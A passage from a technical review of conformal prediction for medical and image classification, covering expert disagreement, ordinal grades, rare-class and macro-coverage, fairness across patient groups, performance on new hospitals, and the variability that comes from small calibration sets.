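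APS and RAPS reached or nearly reached their targets on the same tiles, but the way they build their sets may have hidden the same shortfall. In this study, both keep the label that takes the total probability past the threshold, which pushes coverage above the target, as with the software defaults in the ImageNet section.

### Covering the experts' opinions

Conformal prediction can account for disagreement if the coverage guarantee applies to an expert's opinion instead of the majority vote. Coverage is then the share of experts whose label is in the set, averaged over all cases. In the example with three votes for "negative" and one for "low-grade", a set containing only "negative" scores 75% instead of 100%.

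Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured the difference on photographs of 1,949 cases of skin conditions in 419 classes. Several dermatologists had ranked the plausible diagnoses for each case, and the researchers turned these rankings into a probability for each diagnosis. When they calibrated the prediction sets on the top diagnosis alone, with a target of 73%, the sets reached that target for the top diagnosis but covered only 62% of the experts' opinions.

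Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, changes only the calibration labels:

1. For each calibration case, draw a label at random according to the experts' probabilities.
2. Repeat this m times, so that each case appears m times in the calibration set, possibly with different labels.
3. Calibrate the threshold on all these labels, with a small correction for the repetition.

With m = 1, the usual guarantee of 1 − α holds for the experts' opinions, but coverage depends heavily on the random draws. A larger m reduces this variation but lowers the proven guarantee to 1 − 2α, although coverage in the experiments stayed close to 1 − α. With m = 10, the sets covered 73% of the experts' opinions, and their average size rose from 2.66 to 4.57. A reader who saw only the sizes would prefer the first method for its smaller sets, so a report has to state whether its coverage refers to a vote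 or to individual opinions.

*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) also uses calibration cases that each have a distribution over labels. Such distributions are hard to obtain because several specialists have to label every case. Walls and colleagues tried the Monte Carlo method on images of radio galaxies and concluded that this difficulty severely limits its use in their field.

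### Spinal stenosis: full sets and uneven grades

In *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, Cina, Monzon and colleagues (2026) studied SpineNet, a network that grades spinal canal narrowing on MRI scans with four ordered labels: normal, mild, moderate and severe. They applied it to 1,689 spinal levels from 340 patients at a Swiss hospital. They split the data 1,000 times into equal calibration and test halves, always keeping all levels from one patient in the same half.

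On these scans, SpineNet's first choice was right for 95% of normal levels, 12% of mild ones, 13% of moderate ones and 48% of severe ones. Weighted by how common each grade was, its overall accuracy was about 33%, lower than the 46% it would have reached by always answering "mild".

One of the four methods, top-k, gives every case the same number of labels. Its score is the rank of the true grade in the network's ordering, and calibration picks the smallest k that reaches the target coverage. At α = 0.05, three grades were not enough, so k was 4. Every set therefore contained all four grades, and coverage was 100%.

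The other methods were LAC, APS and LAC with a separate threshold for each grade. All of them came close to the target overall, but they differed on moderate stenosis:

| Method | Coverage of moderate cases, α = 0.05 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 87% | 71% | 67% |
| APS | 86% | 69% | 66% |
| Top-k | 100% | 71% | 58% |
| Separate thresholds | about 95% | about 85% | about 80% |

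Separate thresholds also gave the smallest sets. These averaged 2.87 grades at α = 0.05, compared with 3.51 for APS, and 1.93 at α = 0.2, compared with 2.47. This is surprising, because separate thresholds often make sets larger. Cina and colleagues explain that a rare, difficult class can have a lenient threshold without affecting many cases. But "mild" was the most common grade, and SpineNet classified 85% of mild cases as normal, so it seems more likely that separate thresholds corrected this bias. A shared threshold lenient enough to include "mild" in those cases also includes many wrong grades elsewhere, whereas separate thresholds can be lenient for "mild" and strict for "normal".

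Even so, the sets were not very informative. At a 90% coverage target, they contained an average of 2.42 of the four grades, ranging from 2.02 when the true grade was normal to 2.66 when it was severe. Coverage was also equal across grades but not across spinal levels. At α = 0.15, coverage at the lowest level, between the last lumbar vertebra and the sacrum, was 77%, below the 85% target.

### What ordered labels change

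At α = 0.15, the top-k sets contained three grades and missed 29% of moderate cases. In each missed case, SpineNet had ranked "moderate" last, so the set was "normal, mild, severe". Such a set is hard to interpret, because a canal that might be mildly or severely narrowed might presumably also be moderately narrowed. Cina and colleagues list their methods' failure to account for the order of the grades as a limitation.

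In *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022) had already built sets without gaps for the same disease. Their method starts with the most probable grade and repeatedly adds the more probable of the two neighbouring grades until the total probability passes a calibrated threshold. They tested it with a different network on scans from 409 patients. At a 90% target, the sets averaged 1.28 grades, the same as with LAC. The network was accurate and there were only four grades, so its probabilities almost never had two separate peaks, and LAC's sets rarely had gaps.

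The average set sizes of 1.28 and 2.42 are for the same disease, number of grades and target, but they don't show which method is better because the mix of cases differed. In Lu and colleagues' data, 67% of the gradings were "no stenosis", while 16% of the levels in the Swiss data were normal. Lu and colleagues' sets were small on average, but their size still helped to find unusual scans. Among the 70 patients with the largest average sets, 17 had a significant anomaly, such as metal implants or a tumour, compared with 5 in a random sample of 70.

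The choice of method matters more when the probabilities have two peaks. Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, give an example with five ordered classes and probabilities of 0.09, 0.12, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.35. The two most probable classes are 3 and 5, so LAC can return a set that leaves out class 4. A method that adds neighbouring classes one at a time starts with class 3, then adds classes 2 and 1, because both are more probable than class 4, which it must add before it can reach class 5. That set has a total probability of 0.61, while classes 3 to 5 would have 0.79 with the same number of labels.

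*Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by searching all unbroken ranges that contain the most probable class and taking the shortest one that reaches the threshold. On three datasets, its sets were about 15% shorter on average than those of earlier methods.

Haas and colleagues use a score that compares cumulative probabilities:

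s(y) = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ (F(k) − 1[y ≤ k])², summed over k = 1, …, K − 1.

F(k) is the model's probability that the class is k or lower, and 1[y ≤ k] equals 1 if y is at most k and 0 otherwise. Sets built with this score never have gaps, whatever the probabilities are. In the example, the three-label set is again classes 3 to 5.

An order also makes it possible to measure how badly a set misses. If the true class is 5, the set "1, 2, 3" misses by two steps and the set "2, 3, 4" by one. Counting zero when the set contains the true class, the expected distance in the example is 0.74 steps for classes 1 to 3 and 0.30 for classes 3 to 5. The interval score combines this distance with size:

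interval score = (highest class − lowest class) + (2/α) × distance of the true class from the set.

At α = 0.1, a miss by one step counts as much as 20 steps of extra width, so widening every set by one step is worthwhile only if it prevents one-step misses in more than 5% of cases. In tests on medical images, photographs of faces and tabular data, Haas and colleagues' sets tended to miss by less than those of other methods, but Zhang and colleagues' method often gave smaller sets.

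Haas and colleagues argue that filling gaps matters most when experts disagree. Some doctors may expect a patient with advanced melanoma to live less than a year and others well over five. A set with only these two answers has size 2, which makes the case look fairly certain, while the unbroken range has size 4. The range describes the uncertainty better, but it increases average set size and may add almost nothing to coverage.

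The smear classes negative, low-grade and high-grade are ordered by severity, but "artefact" has no place in that order. The order matters to the patient. If all four experts see a high-grade lesion, coverage, F1 and the Jaccard coefficient are zero for both the set "low-grade" and the set "negative", although only "low-grade" indicates an abnormality.

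## Image collections with many rare classes: coverage for each class

Separate thresholds corrected the coverage of moderate stenosis because there were only four grades and hundreds of calibration cases. Image collections can have thousands of classes, many with only a few labelled images. A shared threshold may leave rare classes mostly uncovered, while separate thresholds can produce sets with hundreds of labels.

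*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical doctor whose software lists possible diagnoses for head scans. The lists contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but they only include common and fairly harmless conditions, such as concussion, and never bleeding inside the skull. The 90% average doesn't reveal this omission because few patients have such bleeding.

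Coverage also varies by class on ImageNet. With a shared threshold and a 90% target, Ding and colleagues measured coverage of 89.8% over all images, but 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. ImageNet's classes are roughly equally common, so this difference probably comes from how hard the objects are to recognise. Rarity makes the problem worse because a classifier that has seen few examples of a class tends to give it a low probability, which makes the prediction sets more likely to leave it out. Because the class is rare, these omissions hardly change the overall coverage.

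### One threshold per class

To guarantee coverage for every class, the user calibrates each class on its own images. The minimum of 1/α − 1 calibration cases from the first section then applies to each class, so each needs at least 9 images for a 90% target and 19 for 95%. Every prediction set includes any class with fewer calibration images, because even that class's highest calibration score would be too low a threshold.

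Suppose a collection has 1,000 classes and 50,000 calibration images, and 300 of the classes have only five images each. With a 90% target for each class, every prediction set contains those 300 labels. If the other 700 classes add two labels on average, the average set size is 302. The rare classes make up only 3% of the images, but every user has to read past their labels. Coverage for these classes is 100% because their labels are always included, whether or not the classifier can recognise them. A shared threshold could omit all 300 labels and still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 92.8% of the remaining images.

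In a test similar to this example, Ding and colleagues calibrated on an average of ten images per ImageNet class, drawn at random, so about a third of the classes would have had eight or fewer. Prediction sets averaged 354 labels with a separate threshold for each class and 1.9 with a shared threshold.

Reaching the minimum doesn't make a class's coverage reliable. With ten images and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. If all ten images come from the easiest 80% of the class, the class's true coverage is below 80%. This has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, so about 107 of 1,000 such classes would have coverage below 80%. The guarantee still holds, because it applies to the average over possible calibration sets.

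### Pooling classes with similar scores

Ding and colleagues proposed a compromise that calibrates similar classes together:

1. Split the calibration set into two parts.
2. In the first part, describe each class by the scores below which 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of its images fall.
3. Group classes with similar descriptions, using a standard clustering algorithm. Set aside classes with too few images to describe.
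4. In the second part, compute one threshold per cluster from all its images. For the classes set aside, use a threshold computed from the whole second part.

Classes in a cluster needn't look alike. Mittens and guacamole can share a threshold if the classifier finds them equally difficult.

Each cluster reaches the target coverage, but a class within it may not. If the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in a cluster differ by at most ε, each class has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. With a 90% target (α = 0.1) and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is 85%. The classes set aside in step 3 have no such guarantee.

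The table shows the results with LAC at a 90% target. In each cell, the first number is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, and the second is the average set size. The columns give the average number of calibration images per class.

| Dataset | Thresholds | 10 images | 20 images | 75 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Shared | 5.2 / 1.9 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 5.2 / 1.9 |
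| | Separate | 7.7 / 354.4 | 5.4 / 23.0 | 2.8 / 4.2 |
| | Clustered | 4.9 / 2.5 | 3.9 / 2.7 | 2.8 / 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Shared | 4.0 / 8.1 | 4.0 / 7.9 | 4.1 / 8.0 |
| | Separate | 7.6 / 47.2 | 5.6 / 19.3 | 3.2 / 10.8 |
| | Clustered | 4.2 / 8.9 | 3.6 / 8.9 | 2.8 / 9.1 |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | Shared | 4.5 / 6.9 | 4.5 / 6.9 | 4.6 / 6.9 |
| | Separate | 7.6 / 136.5 | 5.4 / 18.0 | 3.0 / 9.3 |
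| | Clustered | 4.5 / 7.1 | 3.9 / 7.1 | 2.9 / 7.9 |
| iNaturalist (663 families of species) | Shared | 7.0 / 3.1 | 7.0 / 3.1 | 7.0 / 3.2 |
| | Separate | 8.7 / 469.4 | 7.8 / 364.0 | 4.8 / 55.3 |
| | Clustered | 6.9 / 3.1 | 6.4 / 3.4 | 5.3 / 3.8 |

The distance counts coverage both above and below the target. A class included in every set has 100% coverage, which is 10 points above the target. Such classes explain much of the 7.7-point distance for separate thresholds on ImageNet. With 20 images per class, clustering reduced the distance on ImageNet from 5.2 points to 3.9 while adding less than one label per set.

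Changing the score can also help. RAPS with a shared threshold had a distance of only 3.0 points on ImageNet, with about five labels per set. For classes with fewer than about ten calibration images, Ding and colleagues recommend a shared threshold, because there is too little data for either alternative. They recommend separate thresholds without reservation only when the rarest class has about 100 calibration images.

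### Macro-coverage

Their iNaturalist test left out every family with fewer than 250 images. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, kept the rare classes. They used Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs from a plant-identification app, with 1,081 species, and a version of iNaturalist with 8,142 species. They also introduced macro-coverage, the plain average of the class coverages:

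macro-coverage = (1/K) Σ (coverage of class y), summed over all K classes.

Marginal coverage weights each class by how common it is, while macro-coverage weights all classes equally. The message filter from the first section, which calls everything harmless, has 95% marginal coverage but 50% macro-coverage, the average of 100% for harmless messages and 0% for harmful ones. Because macro-coverage is still an average, it can be 90% across 1,000 classes even if 100 of them are never covered, as long as the other 900 always are.

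The smallest sets with a given macro-coverage contain every label for which

p(y|x) / p(y) ≥ t,

where p(y|x) is the true probability of label y for image x, p(y) is the share of all images that belong to class y, and t is a cut-off. To see why, consider adding species y to the sets of all images that look like x. This costs one label per such image. It raises macro-coverage by 1/K times the share of the species' own images that look like x. By Bayes' rule, the gain per label is p(y|x) / (K × p(y)), so the best method adds labels in the order of this ratio.

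Suppose a photograph has a 97% chance of showing a species that makes up 5% of the collection, and a 3% chance of showing one that makes up 0.01%. The ratios of each species' probability to its share of the collection are 19.4 and 300, so the rare species enters the prediction set first.

In practice, the user replaces both probabilities with estimates and uses the negative ratio as the score. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon calibrated this prevalence-adjusted score with an ordinary shared threshold, which guarantees only marginal coverage. They also tried blending each class's own threshold with the shared one. These are some of their results at a 90% target:

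| Dataset | Method | Marginal coverage | Macro-coverage | Species covered at most half the time | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pl@ntNet | Shared threshold, LAC | 90.7% | 52.5% | 38.9% | 1.57 |
| | Clustered | 88.2% | 51.3% | 39.8% | 1.57 |
| | Shared threshold, adjusted score | 90.2% | 75.5% | 16.7% | 2.57 |
| | Blended thresholds | 90.8% | 85.6% | 9.8% | 7.58 |
| | Separate thresholds | 91.2% | 97.6% | 0% | 780 |
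| iNaturalist | Shared threshold, LAC | 90.2% | 84.9% | 5.8% | 10.9 |
| | Clustered | 88.0% | 84.5% | 5.9% | 8.4 |
| | Shared threshold, adjusted score | 90.0% | 87.5% | 4.2% | 11.3 |
| | Blended thresholds | 93.4% | 94.7% | 1.0% | 55.8 |
| | Separate thresholds | 95.4% | 99.2% | 0% | 7,430 |

The results in the first row look excellent in a report that gives only marginal coverage and set size, but those sets missed 421 species at least half the time. That count is rough because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images, and a species with one test image can only have 0% or 100% coverage. Macro-coverage averages out much of this noise.

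Clustering didn't help the rare species, because it gave them the threshold computed from all classes. It also missed the marginal coverage target. Under a shared threshold, common species have coverage above 90%, which offsets the lower coverage of rare species. Clustering probably reduced coverage for the common species to 90% without raising it for the rare ones.

The adjusted score more than halved the number of badly covered Pl@ntNet species and added one label to each set. If the app never suggests a rare species, users keep confirming the common one it resembles, and a classifier retrained on their answers can get even worse at recognising the rare one.

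Blending works well because rare labels usually have tiny probabilities. In the table, each class's own threshold has a weight of at least 99%. Suppose a rare species' own threshold is 1, which puts it in every set, and the shared threshold is 0.83. With a weight of 99%, the blended threshold is 0.9983, so the species enters a set only if its probability is at least 0.17%. This cutoff keeps most of the 1,081 species out of most sets. The proven marginal guarantee falls to 1 − 2α, although measured coverage stayed above 90%.

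### A guarantee for the average class

Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, changed the calibration so that macro-coverage itself reaches the target:

1. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration image.
2. Give every class a total weight of 1/K and divide it equally among the class's calibration images. If a class has no images, put its weight on an infinite score.
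3. Let Δ be the largest weight of any single image, and lower α to α′ = α − Δ. If α′ is negative, return full sets.
4. Otherwise, take as the threshold the smallest score for which at least 1 − α′ of the total weight lies at or below it.

Each image in a class with two calibration images then counts as much as 50 images in a class with 100. The correction in step 3 is small when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, a class with a single image gives Δ = 0.001, which raises the internal target from 90% to 90.1%. Using a separate threshold for each class would put that class in every prediction set.

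The tests used reduced versions of the two collections, without the rarest classes: 330 Pl@ntNet species and 857 iNaturalist species.

| Thresholds | Score | iNaturalist, 90% target: macro-coverage | Average size | Pl@ntNet, 95% target: average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | LAC | 89.4% | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Shared | Adjusted | 89.8% | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Separate | LAC | 94.0% | 206.4 | 263.4 |
| Weighted | LAC | 90.1% | 11.3 | 9.2 |
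| Weighted | Adjusted | 90.1% | 7.5 | 4.4 |

On both collections, the weighted method with the adjusted score produced the smallest sets of any method that reached the macro-coverage target. With a separate threshold for each class, the average set on iNaturalist grew from 206 to 827 of the 857 labels when the target rose from 90% to 95%, presumably because most species had at least the 9 calibration images needed for 90% but fewer than the 19 needed for 95%.

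Classes with no calibration images remain a problem because, if their combined weight exceeds α′, the threshold is infinite and every set contains every class. In the complete Pl@ntNet collection, 105 of the 1,081 species, or 9.7%, had no calibration images in the split that Ding, Fermanian and Salmon used. At a 90% target, the weighted method would have to cover about 99.8% of the other species' combined weight, so its sets would probably be very large. At a 95% target, every set would contain all 1,081 species.

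The user may choose the weights after seeing how many calibration images each class has, and can give no weight to species that have none. The sets then stay small, but the guarantee no longer applies to those species. Weights can also favour some classes, or treat a group of classes as one, such as all species of a genus. If w is a group's weight and ρ is its share of the images, the smallest sets contain the labels for which (w/ρ) × p(y|x) is at least t. In one Pl@ntNet test, Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber weighted the 33 rarest species ten times as heavily as the others. The weighted average coverage was 65.6% with LAC and a shared threshold, and 90.1% with the weighted method.

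*Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2026) clusters images instead of classes and adjusts the classifier's probabilities using the label frequencies among similar calibration images. In 15 of 16 comparisons, more classes reached the coverage target with this method than with competing methods, but it guarantees only marginal coverage.

### Patient groups

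The same trade-off arises between groups of patients. In this invented example, three quarters of the patients belong to group A, and the classifier is less accurate for group B.

| | Coverage, group A | Size, group A | Coverage, group B | Size, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 93% | 1.4 | 81% | 1.5 |
| One threshold per group | 90% | 1.3 | 90% | 2.1 |

With the shared threshold, the two groups' sets are almost equally large, but group B's omit the true class much more often. Separate thresholds equalise coverage by giving group B larger sets. Trimming those sets to group A's size would reduce group B's coverage to below 81%. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) describes equalized coverage and equalized set size as rival standards of fairness, and the choice matters because larger sets can also affect how accurately people decide. A report therefore needs to give both coverage and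 set size for each group.

Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, studied skin-lesion predictions by sex, age and ethnicity, with an 80% coverage target. Their main dataset, ISIC 2019, has eight conditions and mostly Caucasian patients. For each condition, they report how often the true label was among the two most probable labels in the set. This figure was between 80% and 100% for men and women in all three age ranges. Coverage for a condition can't be lower than this figure, which suggests that it reached the target.

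Some of these groups are tiny, however. Dermatofibroma, the rarest condition, has about 48 test images, or an average of eight for each combination of sex and age range. One miss among eight images lowers coverage by 12.5 percentage points. The study shows set sizes by sex and age only in charts, with no table of coverage and average size for each group, so a reader can't tell whether older patients, for example, needed larger sets to reach the same coverage.

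The comparison by ethnicity is weaker still. Most prediction sets contained several labels in a second dataset, from a hospital with Asian patients, but that dataset has twelve conditions instead of eight, so the larger sets may have nothing to do with ethnicity.

Calibrating separately for each combination of sex, age and condition would leave some groups with too few images. Of the 1,488 calibration images from ISIC 2019, about 15 would show dermatofibroma. A 90% target requires at least nine images per group, so if those 15 were divided among six combinations of sex and age range, at most one combination would have enough.

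Other medical studies report either set size or coverage, but not both. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* compares accuracy and average set size across sexes and races, but groups with equally small sets can have different coverage. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* checks coverage by ethnicity when a model is moved from one hospital to another. For predicting deaths, the ordinary method met its coverage target in only one of six groups, while a version that reweights the calibration patients met it in five.

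Even a report with both figures can mislead if the groups have different mixes of cases. Suppose group A's sets average 1.3 labels for easy lesions and 3.2 for hard ones, while group B's average 1.2 and 3.0. Group A has larger sets for both kinds of lesion. But if 80% of group A's lesions are easy and only 30% of group B's are, group A's overall average is 1.68 labels and group B's is 2.46.

In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in data on US workers' occupations. For 183 combinations of education level and α in the 2018 data, the difference in set size between men and women within the education level was in the opposite direction to the overall difference. After they weighted the two groups so that the classifier's outputs had a similar distribution in both, 101 reversals remained, none of them large.

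Equal coverage for whole groups can also hide differences between those groups within a single class. When Gao and colleagues predicted people's occupations from short biographies, they calibrated men and women separately at a 90% target, yet coverage for male and female surgeons differed by 16.1 points. They reduced this gap to 9.0 points by adjusting the scores within each occupation before calibrating each sex, and the average set grew by only 0.012 labels. But each sex's overall coverage stayed the same, so raising coverage for one sex in some occupations meant lowering it for that sex in others.

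## Kidney disease: small sets that lose their coverage on new data

Separate thresholds give rare classes their coverage but sometimes make the sets very large. The opposite can happen when a hospital uses a classifier on patients unlike those in the calibration set: the sets are small but have lost their coverage. Eniolade (2026) gives an extreme example in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*.

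Eniolade trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease from 24 items of patient data, such as blood creatinine and whether the patient has diabetes. The data came from 400 patients, 250 with the disease, at a hospital in Vellore, India. Eniolade used 279 patients for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing, and built prediction sets using LAC scores and a 90% coverage target. Eniolade then used the same models and thresholds to build sets for 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, 23 of whom had the disease.

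| Model | India: coverage | Average size | Singletons | Boston: coverage | Average size | Singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 1.07 | 93.4% | 23.7% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 0.97 | 96.7% | 20.6% | 0.80 | 80.4% |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 0.97 | 96.7% | 22.7% | 0.47 | 47.4% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 0.92 | 91.8% | 21.6% | 0.94 | 93.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 1.00 | 100% | 24.7% | 0.99 | 99.0% |

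On the Indian test patients, four of the five models met the target. Naive Bayes gave every patient a single label and was wrong once. The random forest, XGBoost and the support vector machine gave no wrong single labels, since their only misses were empty sets.

The coverage guarantee holds however inaccurate a model's probabilities are, yet Eniolade attributes the low coverage of logistic regression to its inaccurate probabilities. Chance is a plausible explanation. Logistic regression covered 49 of the 61 test patients. With 60 calibration patients, a valid method would cover 49 or fewer about 6% of the time, and testing five models made it more likely that at least one would have coverage this low.

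In Boston, coverage was between 21% and 25%, and no set contained two labels. For four of the models, only 23% to 26% of the singletons were right. XGBoost's singletons were right 48% of the time, but XGBoost returned an empty set for 51 of the 97 patients.

Logistic regression gave each of the 97 patients a single label and was right for 23 of them. Since 23 patients had kidney disease, it probably labelled everyone as having it. A program that always answered "no kidney disease" would have reached 76% coverage.

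Eniolade also scored the models on a checklist for clinical use, which requires at least 70% of prediction sets on the new cohort to be singletons. Four models met this requirement and XGBoost did not, although its singletons were right about twice as often as the others'. Eniolade warns that the singleton rate means little without coverage.

### How far the result generalises

Eniolade presents the Boston comparison as a stress test rather than an estimate of performance in practice. The Boston data are a demonstration sample meant for workshops and software development. They lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled those in with typical values from the Indian training data. In addition, the Indian data record blood urea, while the Boston data record blood urea nitrogen, which is about half as large, and Eniolade doesn't mention converting between them.

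The models could barely distinguish Boston patients who had kidney disease from those who did not. In the Indian test data, they gave every patient with the disease a higher probability of disease than every patient without it. In the Boston data, they did this for only 48% to 58% of the pairs made up of one patient with the disease and one without, and chance would give 50%. With 97 patients, the measured coverage has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which leaves no doubt that coverage failed, but the size of the failure is a poor guide to what would happen at another hospital.

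Eniolade names the drop in the share of patients with the disease, from 62.5% to 23.7%, as the most direct cause of the inaccurate probabilities in Boston. That drop can't explain most of the lost coverage. The one Indian test patient whom naive Bayes missed had the disease, so the model's coverage would have risen to about 99% if only the mix of sick and healthy patients had changed. The 12 patients whom logistic regression missed were all healthy, so its coverage would have fallen to 60% under the same change. The rest of the loss must come from the missing or mismatched inputs, or from differences between Indian and Boston patients with the same diagnosis.

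### Why the sets didn't grow

Once calibration has fixed the threshold, the size of a set depends only on the probabilities the model gives the new input, not on the true label. If the model gives a healthy patient a 99% probability of kidney disease, the set is as small as it would be for a sick patient given the same probability.

Even a model that becomes less confident may not return larger sets. The random forest, XGBoost and the support vector machine were so accurate in India that the cut-off for including a label was a probability above 50%, which two labels can't both reach. When one of these models is unsure and neither label reaches the cut-off, say with probabilities of 55% and 45%, it returns an empty set. More uncertainty therefore makes the average set smaller, which is why XGBoost's average fell by half.

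With more labels and a more lenient threshold, sets can grow and still fall short. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, trained networks to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale and calibrated them on 366 photographs from the same collection. They then tested them on 455 photographs from another Indian clinic. These are two of their results at a 90% target:

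| Network and score | Coverage, original source | Average size | Coverage, new clinic | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, LAC | 90.5% | 1.20 | 65.7% | 1.39 |
| ResNet-50, APS | 95.4% | 1.66 | 81.4% | 2.34 |

The first network's sets grew by a fifth of a label but still missed more than a third of the true grades. For severe disease, LAC's coverage with this network was only 30%. A clinic that tracked only set size would see the growth and might conclude that the method was adapting to harder images.

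New data don't always lower coverage. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, applied their old threshold to 2,000 cell images from an outside collection and measured 89.8% coverage at a 90% target. Recalibrating on 1,000 of the outside images gave 90.2% on the other 1,000. It's surprising that coverage stayed close to the target, because accuracy had fallen from 99% to 94%. Mehmood and colleagues removed three cell types absent from the outside collection and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. This raises the remaining probabilities, which may have offset the loss of accuracy.

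### Coverage with one calibration set

Even if the new patients do resemble the old ones, a hospital usually calibrates only once, and its coverage then depends on which cases happened to be in the calibration set. With continuous scores and independent cases, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates credit the result to Vovk:

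coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

To see why, replace each calibration score with the share of all cases whose true labels score lower. These shares are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, and its share is exactly the coverage. The k-th smallest of n evenly spread random numbers has the Beta distribution above. Its mean is k/(n+1), and its standard deviation is

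√( k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)) ) ≈ √( α(1 − α)/n ).

For α = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Calibration cases | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | practically zero |

Halving the spread in coverage takes four times as many cases. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 cases enough for most purposes. With the 60 patients in the kidney study, the standard deviation of coverage is 3.8 percentage points.

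These figures are for independent cases. Mehmood and colleagues had 1,282 calibration images for their original threshold, but the images came from only about six patients. Coverage therefore probably varies more than the formula suggests, as with the smear tiles.

### Is the theorem at fault?

The coverage guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. This is often cited as an advantage, but Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object to that view in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They trained a network to recognise nine types of colon tissue and calibrated it many times on small samples. With 10 images per sample and a 90% target, average coverage was above 90%, but 19% of the calibrations had coverage below 85%.

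The Beta distribution predicts 20%, so the experiment agrees with the theory. Kladny and colleagues call the guarantee mathematically valid but object to how people use it. If a hundred hospitals each calibrated on 10 cases, their average coverage would be about 91%, as guaranteed, but about 20 of them would have coverage below 85%. A hospital with low coverage would use the same poor threshold for every patient until it recalibrated, and higher coverage at other hospitals wouldn't help those patients.

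They also discuss a guarantee for a single calibration set, which gives the probability that coverage stays above a chosen level. They argue that it becomes useful only with very large calibration sets, which seems too pessimistic. With 10 calibration images, the probability that coverage is at least 85% is 80%, almost exactly what they observed. The guarantee is weak with 10 images because coverage varies that much. With 200 images the probability rises to 98.5%, although even 200 labelled cases can be hard to find for a rare disease.

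A hospital with few cases can also choose a stricter threshold. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the usual threshold is the 91st smallest score, which gives only a 55% chance that true coverage is at least 90%. Using the 95th smallest score raises that chance to 94%. Average coverage is then 94.1%, so the sets are larger than a 90% target normally requires. With 1,000 cases, moving from the 901st to the 913th smallest score raises the chance to 91%, while average coverage rises only to 91.2%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) contrasts the same two calibration sizes and proposes a corrected guarantee for small samples.

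### Set size depends on the sample too

A calibration set that happens to contain hard cases raises the threshold and enlarges every set. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, measure this effect with what they call set stability:

set stability = Var( E[#C(X) | calibration set] ).

This is the variance of the average set size from one calibration set to the next. Interval stability, the measure for detecting random empty sets, does not include this variance.

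A method that adapts its scores to each input, calibrated on 30 cases with a 90% target, produced sets averaging 2.32 labels for skin images, with a standard deviation of 0.68 between calibrations. For microscope images of kidney tissue, the average was 4.30 and the standard deviation 0.83. Adding 1,000 labelled cases reduced the standard deviations to 0.06 for skin and 0.12 for kidney tissue. Two developers who each calibrated the method on 30 skin images could easily report average set sizes of 1.7 and 3.0.

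*Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) gives a formula for large samples, which amounts to

standard deviation of average size ≈ (labels added per unit of coverage) × √( α(1 − α)/n ).

The last factor is the standard deviation of coverage, so size is unstable where raising coverage adds many labels. The two invented classifiers from the section on random empty sets illustrate this. Raising coverage from 90% to 93.75% added 0.10 labels to classifier A's large sets and 0.30 to classifier B's small ones. That is roughly 0.03 labels per percentage point for A and 0.08 for B. With 100 calibration cases, the average size has a standard deviation of about 0.08 labels for A and 0.24 for B, so B's average size is less stable even though its sets are smaller.

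When there are many labels, each percentage point of probability can add many of them to the set. Papamichalis and colleagues found that for Qwen2.5, a language model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 word pieces, a threshold increase worth 9.4 percentage points of probability added 1,068 word pieces to the set.

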